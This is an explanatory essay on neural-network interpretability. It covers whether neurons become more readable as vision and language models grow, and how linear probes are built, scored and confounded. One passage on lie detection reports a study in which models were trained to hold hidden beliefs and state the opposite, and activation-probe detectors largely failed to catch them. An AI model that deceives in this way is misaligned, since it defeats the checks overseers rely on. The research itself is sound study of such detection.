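Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, doubted that the valley exists in language models. In an exchange quoted in the same post, he observed that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard. The post's author replied that the curve allows for this, since one-layer transformers could sit at the left end with linear regression, GPT-2 could be near the bottom of the valley, and no language model might have passed it yet. That is consistent, but a curve that falls, rises and falls again will fit almost any short series of models unless someone says beforehand where each model belongs on it.

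It also matters which part of the network Nanda's remark refers to. The toy transformers that Elhage and colleagues understood best had no MLP layers, and so no neurons. Anthropic (2023) examined a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer and concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". A one-layer network can therefore have readable attention heads and unreadable neurons.

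In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people understand individual units. They showed online workers nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did. The workers then picked which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters.

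With photographs as examples, the workers were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the two newest designs were somewhat harder to interpret. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the better classifiers were no easier to understand.

Even the 80% figure overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two test images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole data set. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, the workers did much worse. They had learned what activates a unit most strongly but not how it responds to other images.

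AlexNet was not among the nine models, so the study does not contradict Olah's comparison. It shows that neurons did not keep getting clearer after InceptionV1. Most of the models differed in design as well as size. The study isolates the effect of training data better than the effect of size, for example by comparing one design trained on a million images with the same design trained on 400 million. The extra data made little difference overall, though it may have made later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear.

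*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large-scale measurement for language models. It used GPT-4 to study all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score was usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

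Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and considered most of those neurons not very interesting. The team also explained neurons in models of different sizes. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university notes on this work, reports that the scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. At face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if larger networks had clearer concepts.

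However, the scores depend on the method as well as the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and more capable explainers got higher scores. The explanations also had to be short, so a neuron with a clear but complicated function would score poorly. OpenAI suggested that larger models may score lower because their later layers are harder to explain.

A high score also did not prove that a neuron had been understood. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether neurons affect the model in the way their explanations imply. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to years. Given "The year after 1998 is", the model being studied answers 1999. If the neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the value it has for 1950 should push the answer towards 1951. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high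 error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect the explanations implied.

### Coarse concepts and confused ones

By then, most researchers attributed unreadable neurons to superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several things. A network with fewer features than neurons could store its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, and each neuron would still be polysemantic.

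*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet's concepts may therefore have seemed unclear partly because people were examining one neuron at a time.

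In October 2026, Cammarata argued against the superposition explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had studied InceptionV1 with Olah and helped start the GPT-2 XL project, so the essay is partly a retraction. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had devised to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

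Cammarata then trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes and judged all of them broadly legible. The small versions had coarser concepts, but these weren't mixtures of unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. The table compares this account with the two older ones, using cars as the example.

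| Account | What a neuron in a small network responds to | What happens in a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Confused concepts | A jumble of cues that only roughly picks out cars | The neuron picks out cars reliably |
| Superposition | Cars and something unrelated, such as cat faces | Cars and cat faces get separate neurons |
| Coarse concepts | Cars of all kinds | Different kinds of car get separate neurons |

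Small networks are useful to study if their concepts are merely coarse, because a researcher who finds a car neuron has then found a real concept and can look for its subdivisions in a larger model. If the neuron instead responds to a jumble of cues, the researcher has nothing definite to look for.

The coarse account also suggests why toy models might mislead. In the experiment where a network arranged five features as a pentagon, the features occurred independently, so the network could drop or overlap them but had no related features to merge. Images and text are full of related things, so a real network short of space could merge features as well. The toy model shows that networks can pack unrelated features together, but not how often they do so when merging is possible.

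Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that researchers first used to illustrate superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, and nobody seems to have published another circuit with the same structure.

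For neurons that still look polysemantic, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. But enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two concepts, so this explanation could easily be applied to neurons that do respond to unrelated things. It is most convincing when a researcher has saved copies of the network from training and can see each step appear, as Cammarata did.

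Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Even so, the retrained networks are strong evidence against a valley in vision, because they cover a far wider range of sizes than the nine models that people judged in 2023. They are weaker evidence about language. Olah had thought vision and language models quite different, because each feature in a language model is typically active much more rarely, which makes superposition easier.

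### Reading neurons in current language models

Most current language models, unlike GPT-2, use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output weights from the stream instead of adding them, so Cammarata treats the two signs as "poles" and labels each separately.

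In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. By contrast, the earlier GPT-2 XL project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's earlier one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

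Cammarata's colleagues followed in November with a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its expert layers for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

The team then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections by the job they perform. Most neurons had either one job or one that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions include some that the team calls genuinely polysemantic. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in three ways:

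- A second model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Agents used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

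The 95% figure is less impressive than it seems because random text is easy to rule out. Few random passages will come close to activating a neuron that responds to Colorado, and a passage about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% figure is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model, which Huang and colleagues had found missing in the GPT-2 XL explanations.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if customers believe that networks are easy to read, but researchers elsewhere have reached compatible results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and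 in both cases it adds "John". The two inputs have little in common, and an automated description based on them did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

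Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain why neurons looked so bad in earlier comparisons. They searched for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Earlier work had measured an MLP layer's combined output, whose individual entries, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations instead and found circuits about a hundred times smaller.

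A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted instead. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly. In a harder task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

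### What counts as one concept

Whether the John neuron has one concept or two depends on what counts as a single concept. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, lists five criteria researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or is hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The John neuron plays one causal role, but it responds to references to both a piece of software and an evangelist, which are not a coherent set of inputs.

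The studies of 2023 and 2026 therefore did not all measure the same property. The GPT-2 XL project scored short descriptions of what activates a neuron. The Goodfire team counted the functions a neuron performs in the network and treated the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Some neurons that failed in 2023 might pass under the newer definition without any change to the network.

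Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on choices such as whether to group closely related idioms in two languages and how far to look into weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata counts as related. Treating the poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with unrelated functions at its two poles counts as two clean units.

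A neuron that looks clean when it is strongly active might also carry other information in its weak activations. A discussion titled *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier attempt to make neurons readable by changing the function they apply to their inputs. The change made neurons clearer but hurt performance. An extra rescaling step restored performance, and the researchers came to believe it did so partly by letting superposition back in through smaller activations.

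In Goodfire's ablation, removing most of this faint information raised the loss by only 2.9%, which limits how much it can matter on average for the text the team used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up interpretability to explain unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Activations that hardly matter for ordinary text might matter a good deal in those situations. The post also notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the results apply to closed models with undisclosed architectures.

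### Comparisons that change only the size

The difference between the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL and the 90% for Qwen3-32B does not show that language models have passed the valley. Qwen3-32B is about 20 times larger, but it also has gated neurons and was trained on different text. The researchers who studied it also had better tools and used a different criterion for what to count.

Some of these changes have large effects by themselves. Arora and colleagues shrank circuits a hundredfold in a single model by measuring at a different point. In Cammarata's work, changes in architecture alone took the last layer of InceptionV1 from almost unreadable to almost fully readable. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-2 with CRATE, an alternative transformer design, at several sizes. CRATE's neurons were easier to explain at every size. For the six-layer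 models, its average score on one of OpenAI's measures was 103% higher than GPT-2's. Because these effects are so large, we can't infer anything about the effect of size from the gap between 1.7% and 90%. Running the 2026 methods on GPT-2 XL would be a direct check.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in current language models. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai calculated how many of the most active neurons must stay on at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. The table shows the results for the four model families that are not mixtures of experts.

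| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number needed still grows, because the total number of neurons grows faster than the share falls. Accounting for everything the largest Gemma 3 model does at one token would require explaining about twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest.

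inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own figure looks less sparse under a different count. Goodfire kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that the model had selected, but left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If one ranks all of them together, the model needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among its experts. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire tested.

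The falling share fits the coarse-concept account. If a larger model replaces one car neuron with many neurons for particular kinds of car, a sentence about a taxi will use only a few of them. But the share would also fall if larger models had less superposition, because fewer neurons would respond to things unrelated to the text. Counting the neurons a model needs doesn't show whether each one stands for a single concept, so these models provide no good evidence that concepts get clearer with size. The retrained vision networks count against the stronger claim that only large networks have coherent concepts.

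inneratom-ai plans to label neurons next, to test Cammarata's 90% figure. For that study to bear on Olah's curve, it would have to label neurons in the smallest Gemma as well as the largest, with the same tools and the same definition of a single job.

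## How a linear probe works and what its accuracy proves

To build a linear probe, a researcher chooses a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and trains a simple classifier to predict it from a model's activations. This reverses the process of labeling a neuron, where the researcher starts with one unit and looks for the concept it stands for. Because the classifier can combine all the activations, it can pick up a concept that no single neuron represents.

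### From labelled texts to a score

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes for truth on Meta's Llama 2 models. Their procedure is typical:

1. They collected simple statements and labelled each one true or false. One set used the template "The city of [city] is in [country]".
2. They chose a layer and a token position. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the first word cannot reflect whether the whole statement is true. Marks and Tegmark used the residual stream at the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between statements sometimes reflected only that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether or not they were true.
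3. They ran the model on every statement and stored the activations at that position. GPT-2 small would give 768 numbers per statement. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.
4. They trained the probe on some of the statements and tested it on others.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. Given an activation *x* (here, the whole list of numbers), it computes the probability that the statement is true:

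*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one per number in *x*, and *b* is a constant called the bias. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The sum grows when the probe gives the right label a low probability. The last term penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sets λ to 10, after rescaling the activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

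The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no such training. Its weights are *w* = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The researcher computes *w* · *x* for a new statement and classifies the statement as true if the score exceeds a threshold, such as the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

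Accuracy depends on that threshold, so many studies also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true statements the probe labels true against the share of false statements it labels true, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 9, 7 and 4, and three false ones score 6, 3 and 1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even with an AUROC of 1, a probe can be wrong half the time if its threshold is so low that every statement counts as true.

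### A more accurate probe can point away from the concept

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. True statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1), so truth changes only the first number. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. This correlation could arise if another feature, such as the statement's length, raised or lowered both numbers together.

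The difference of the means is (2, 0), so this probe uses only the first number and classifies a statement as true if that number exceeds 2. For true statements, the first number averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The probe therefore misclassifies a true statement only when its first number is more than one standard deviation below average, so its accuracy is about 84%.

The second number has the same average in both classes, so it can't be used on its own to tell true statements from false ones. But it varies with length, which causes most of the error in the first number. If we subtract 0.8 times the second number from the first, the gap between the class averages stays at 2 while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. Accuracy rises to about 95%.

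| Probe | Direction | Rule for "true" | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | first number > 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| Best linear probe | (5.56, −4.44) | first − 0.8 × second > 1.2 | 95% | 0.99 |

For example, the difference-of-means probe would misclassify a true statement whose activation is (1.6, 0.2), because 1.6 is below its threshold of 2. The other probe adjusts for the second number, whose low value suggests a short statement. It computes 1.6 − 0.16 = 1.44, which is above its threshold of 1.2, so it classifies the statement correctly.

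In general, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), the one used in linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark apply this covariance correction when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements. With enough data and no penalty on the weights, logistic regression would find the same direction in this example.

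The best direction for reading truth is 39 degrees away from the direction along which truth changes the activations. Someone who inspected its weights might conclude that a high second number indicates falsehood, although truth has no effect on that number. The best way to read a concept can therefore differ from the way the model stores it, which matters most to researchers who want to change the concept as well as read it. On their own statements, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression and identified directions with more influence on the model's answers. But if the true statements in the data were also longer on average, the difference of means would include length in the direction.

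### Wide activations and memorized labels

High accuracy on the training texts proves almost nothing. If three points on a sheet of paper do not all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the "true" points from the "false" ones however they are labelled. With four points, this is not always possible. For example, no straight line works if one pair of opposite corners of a square is labelled "true" and the other pair "false". In *d* dimensions, a linear probe with a bias term can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on.

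A linear probe can fit arbitrary labels on up to 769 statements at GPT-2 small's width, and on up to 8,193 at Llama 3.1 70B's width of 8,192. A researcher could label 5,000 statements by coin toss and still train a probe on the larger model that gets all 5,000 right. The same probe would do no better than guessing on new statements, so only held-out accuracy is evidence that a probe has learned more than its training labels.

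More flexible probes can memorize far more. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared a linear probe with a quadratic one, which can draw curved boundaries, on the 70-million-parameter Pythia. At that model's width of 512, the linear probe has 513 parameters and the quadratic one has 131,841. They told singular words from plural ones with nearly the same accuracy, 0.919 and 0.917.

Wider activations can also make a probe less accurate on held-out texts, because it has to estimate more weights from the same number of examples. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) reduced Pythia activations to their principal components before training probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews. A well-chosen number of components always did at least as well as the full activations. When the labels contained errors, the best number of components was smaller.

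Width therefore complicates any comparison between small and large models. If a probe for truth works better on a 70-billion-parameter model than on GPT-2 small, the larger model may represent truth more clearly, or the probe may just have had ten times as many numbers to work with. Researchers can partly correct for this by reducing both models' activations to the same number of components, but the reduction may discard a concept that accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

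### Control tasks

A held-out test does not always rule out memorization, because the same words can appear in both the training and test sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. If "cat" is a noun in the training sentences, a probe can label it correctly in a new sentence just by recognizing the word.

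Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to measure how much a probe can memorize. They gave every distinct word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can succeed on new sentences only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

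| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but could memorize random tags almost perfectly. It also often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural probe combined two separate clues, the final "s" and the word's place in a name, into a category of its own.

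The last two rows show why accuracy can mislead. "Untrained layer" means ELMo's word embeddings passed through a layer with random weights. The random tags were harder to memorize from ELMo's second layer than from this untrained one, so the probe on the second layer must have relied less on recognizing individual words. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer is barely better, which could suggest that it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

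*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity as a measure. It tested a method that has the language model itself produce the tags. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on a control task is due entirely to the probe. To recall the random tag for "cat", a probe first has to recognize the word, which it can do only if the activations make the word easy to identify.

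A control task also has to allow the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which intermediate states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer a question directly. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

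A probe can easily have high selectivity even if it reads the wrong property from the activations, because random labels only show how much a probe can memorize. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the intended property.

### Random networks that pass the test

The untrained layer in Hewitt and Liang's experiment did well partly because it started from trained word embeddings. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make a more general argument in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. A wide network with random weights computes many different non-linear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the input. A linear probe only has to find those weights, so it can succeed on an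 untrained network.

In one simulation, researchers tested whether a linear probe could recover a point's two coordinates from a small network's activations. They picked random points in a square, used fixed random cosine functions to turn each point's coordinates into 256 numbers, and fed those numbers into the network. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains. Once the network was about 100 units wide, R² was close to 1 even when the network's weights were random.

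Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests:

- **Reverse predictivity:** use the property to predict the activations, and measure how much of their variation it explains. Suppose a network has 100 equally variable activations, of which two are the coordinates and 98 are unrelated to them. A probe recovers the coordinates perfectly, but the coordinates explain only 2% of the activations' variation.
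- **Spectral concentration:** take the few directions along which the activations vary most, rescale them to equal variance, and measure how much of their variation the property explains.
- **Out-of-distribution generalization:** train the probe under one set of conditions and test it under another. In the simulation, they trained it on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out.

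The table gives results for networks 1,024 units wide. Two of them had learned to output the coordinates, one of them trained with a penalty on large weights.

| Network | R² of the probe | R² in reverse | Variation along the top two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained, no penalty | 1.000 | 0.784 | 80% |
| Trained, with penalty | 1.000 | 0.994 | 99.6% |

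The reverse test can distinguish these networks, although the probe cannot. The other two tests worked less well at this width. The random network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, compared with nearly 1 for the trained networks. Probes on wide random networks also generalized almost as well as probes on trained ones.

The large trained networks that Kutluozen and colleagues tested were vision models, which fell between the two extremes. A probe recovered the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from the activations of DINOv3 with an R² of 0.88. A probe on the same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty. Predicting the activations from the positions gave an R² of 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. Training had clearly strengthened the link between activations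 and positions, but most of the variation in the activations was unrelated to the positions.

A low reverse score would be hard to interpret for a language model, because the model has to represent so many things that even a concept with a perfectly clean direction would account for a tiny share of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their reverse and spectral tests underrate such concepts. Their work is a strong reason to also run every probe on an untrained copy of the model, but it does not show that existing probes on language models have found nothing.

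### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe may find a real, learned property of the activations other than the one the researcher had in mind. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier lie detector on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

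They then negated these facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. New probes trained on all the original topics plus 550 negated statements about companies were right on only 53% to 60% of the negated facts. The probes were small neural networks, but linear probes have the same problem whenever another property matches the labels.

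A probe that picked up no signal would score about 50%, so one that scores 37% has probably picked up a signal that points the wrong way in negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark's data suggest that this signal could be the probability the model assigns to the text. In Llama 2 70B, that probability had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for statements about cities, but −0.63 for their negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that tracks text probability will therefore look like a truth probe until it is tested on negated statements.

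Marks and Tegmark therefore trained some probes on statements and their negations together, so that close association no longer predicted the label. This removes one confusion, but Levinstein and Herrmann list many others. A probe might detect that a statement is true and commonly believed, true and easy to check online, or true and written in the style of Wikipedia. To tell these properties apart from truth, a researcher needs true statements that lack them, with labels that are beyond dispute. The most informative statements would be obscure or contested ones, which are also the hardest to label. In a follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann point out that negation was an easy case to add and that other coincidences will be harder to remove.

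Training a probe without labels does not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probe has to give one a high probability and the other a low one, with the two adding up to one, as probabilities of truth should. At the last layer, the probe met this requirement by giving plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, regardless of which was true. It had learned to detect the word "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

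Even a probe that always matches the truth might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's advice, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, a probe is trained to convert activations into outputs that match the labels, and those outputs need not be the model's beliefs. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for calling a pattern a representation of truth: it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. Probe accuracy is evidence about the first condition, but testing the second requires experiments that change the activations.

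Lie detection has improved since 2023 but remains difficult. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, including two based on activation probes, on 31 open-weight models. All four worked to some extent when a prompt induced the model to lie. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Both activation probes did much worse on these models, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

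Researchers can sometimes separate two properties that usually occur together by reversing the probe, so that it predicts the model's activations from the properties. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Decodability* to test whether the language model BERT represents grammar or only the identities of words. Many words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category, so an ordinary probe for grammar might just recognize the words. Their "encoding probe" took a description of each word's meaning and grammatical role as input. They then removed one part of the description at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became.

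Removing the grammar made the prediction worse, though removing the word meanings made it worse still. BERT's activations therefore contain some grammatical information beyond what the words alone provide. Shen and colleagues also found that a property can be easy to read from a model's activations but explain very little of their variation. In a speech model trained to recognize speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation in those layers' activations. The size of such effects depends on how detailed the description of each property is, so any ranking of the properties is rough.

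### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail because the information is missing, because the researcher chose the wrong layer or had too few examples, or because the model stores the information in a form that the probe cannot read. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62% to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

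The old labels required the probe to combine two facts. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. These two cases form opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two corners. The model already contained the information, but stored it relative to the current player.

GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Suppose a researcher numbers the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday and trains an ordinary linear regression to predict the number. On a perfect circle, Sunday is next to Monday, so no single direction can put them at opposite ends. The best possible regression explains only 66% of the variation in the day numbers. It predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday, the numbers for Wednesday and Friday.

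Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, instead trained a probe with two outputs, whose targets for day α were

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

The probe's two outputs are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so it can place Sunday beside Monday. Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations to five principal components to avoid overfitting. Both outputs are weighted sums of the activations, so the probe is still linear. As they put it, the feature is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but it needs two dimensions instead of a single direction. A set of yes-or-no probes would also have succeeded, since a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, but they would not have revealed the circle.

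Finding the days of the week arranged in a circle doesn't show that the points between two days stand for anything, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation a little towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined such shifts more closely. They found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model mostly stored the time along a separate direction, nearly at right angles to the circle. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

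A model can represent the days of the week in a circle without being able to calculate with it. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and GPT-2 on 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31. GPT-2 solved 8, about what guessing would give, even though its circular representation of the days looks suited to this arithmetic.

A more powerful probe might find such structures, but its success is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that can be worked out from the input. If the activations only record which words the text contains, a large enough neural network could parse the sentence itself. When a powerful probe succeeds where a linear one fails, it may therefore have found information stored in a complicated form, or it may have done computation that the model never did.

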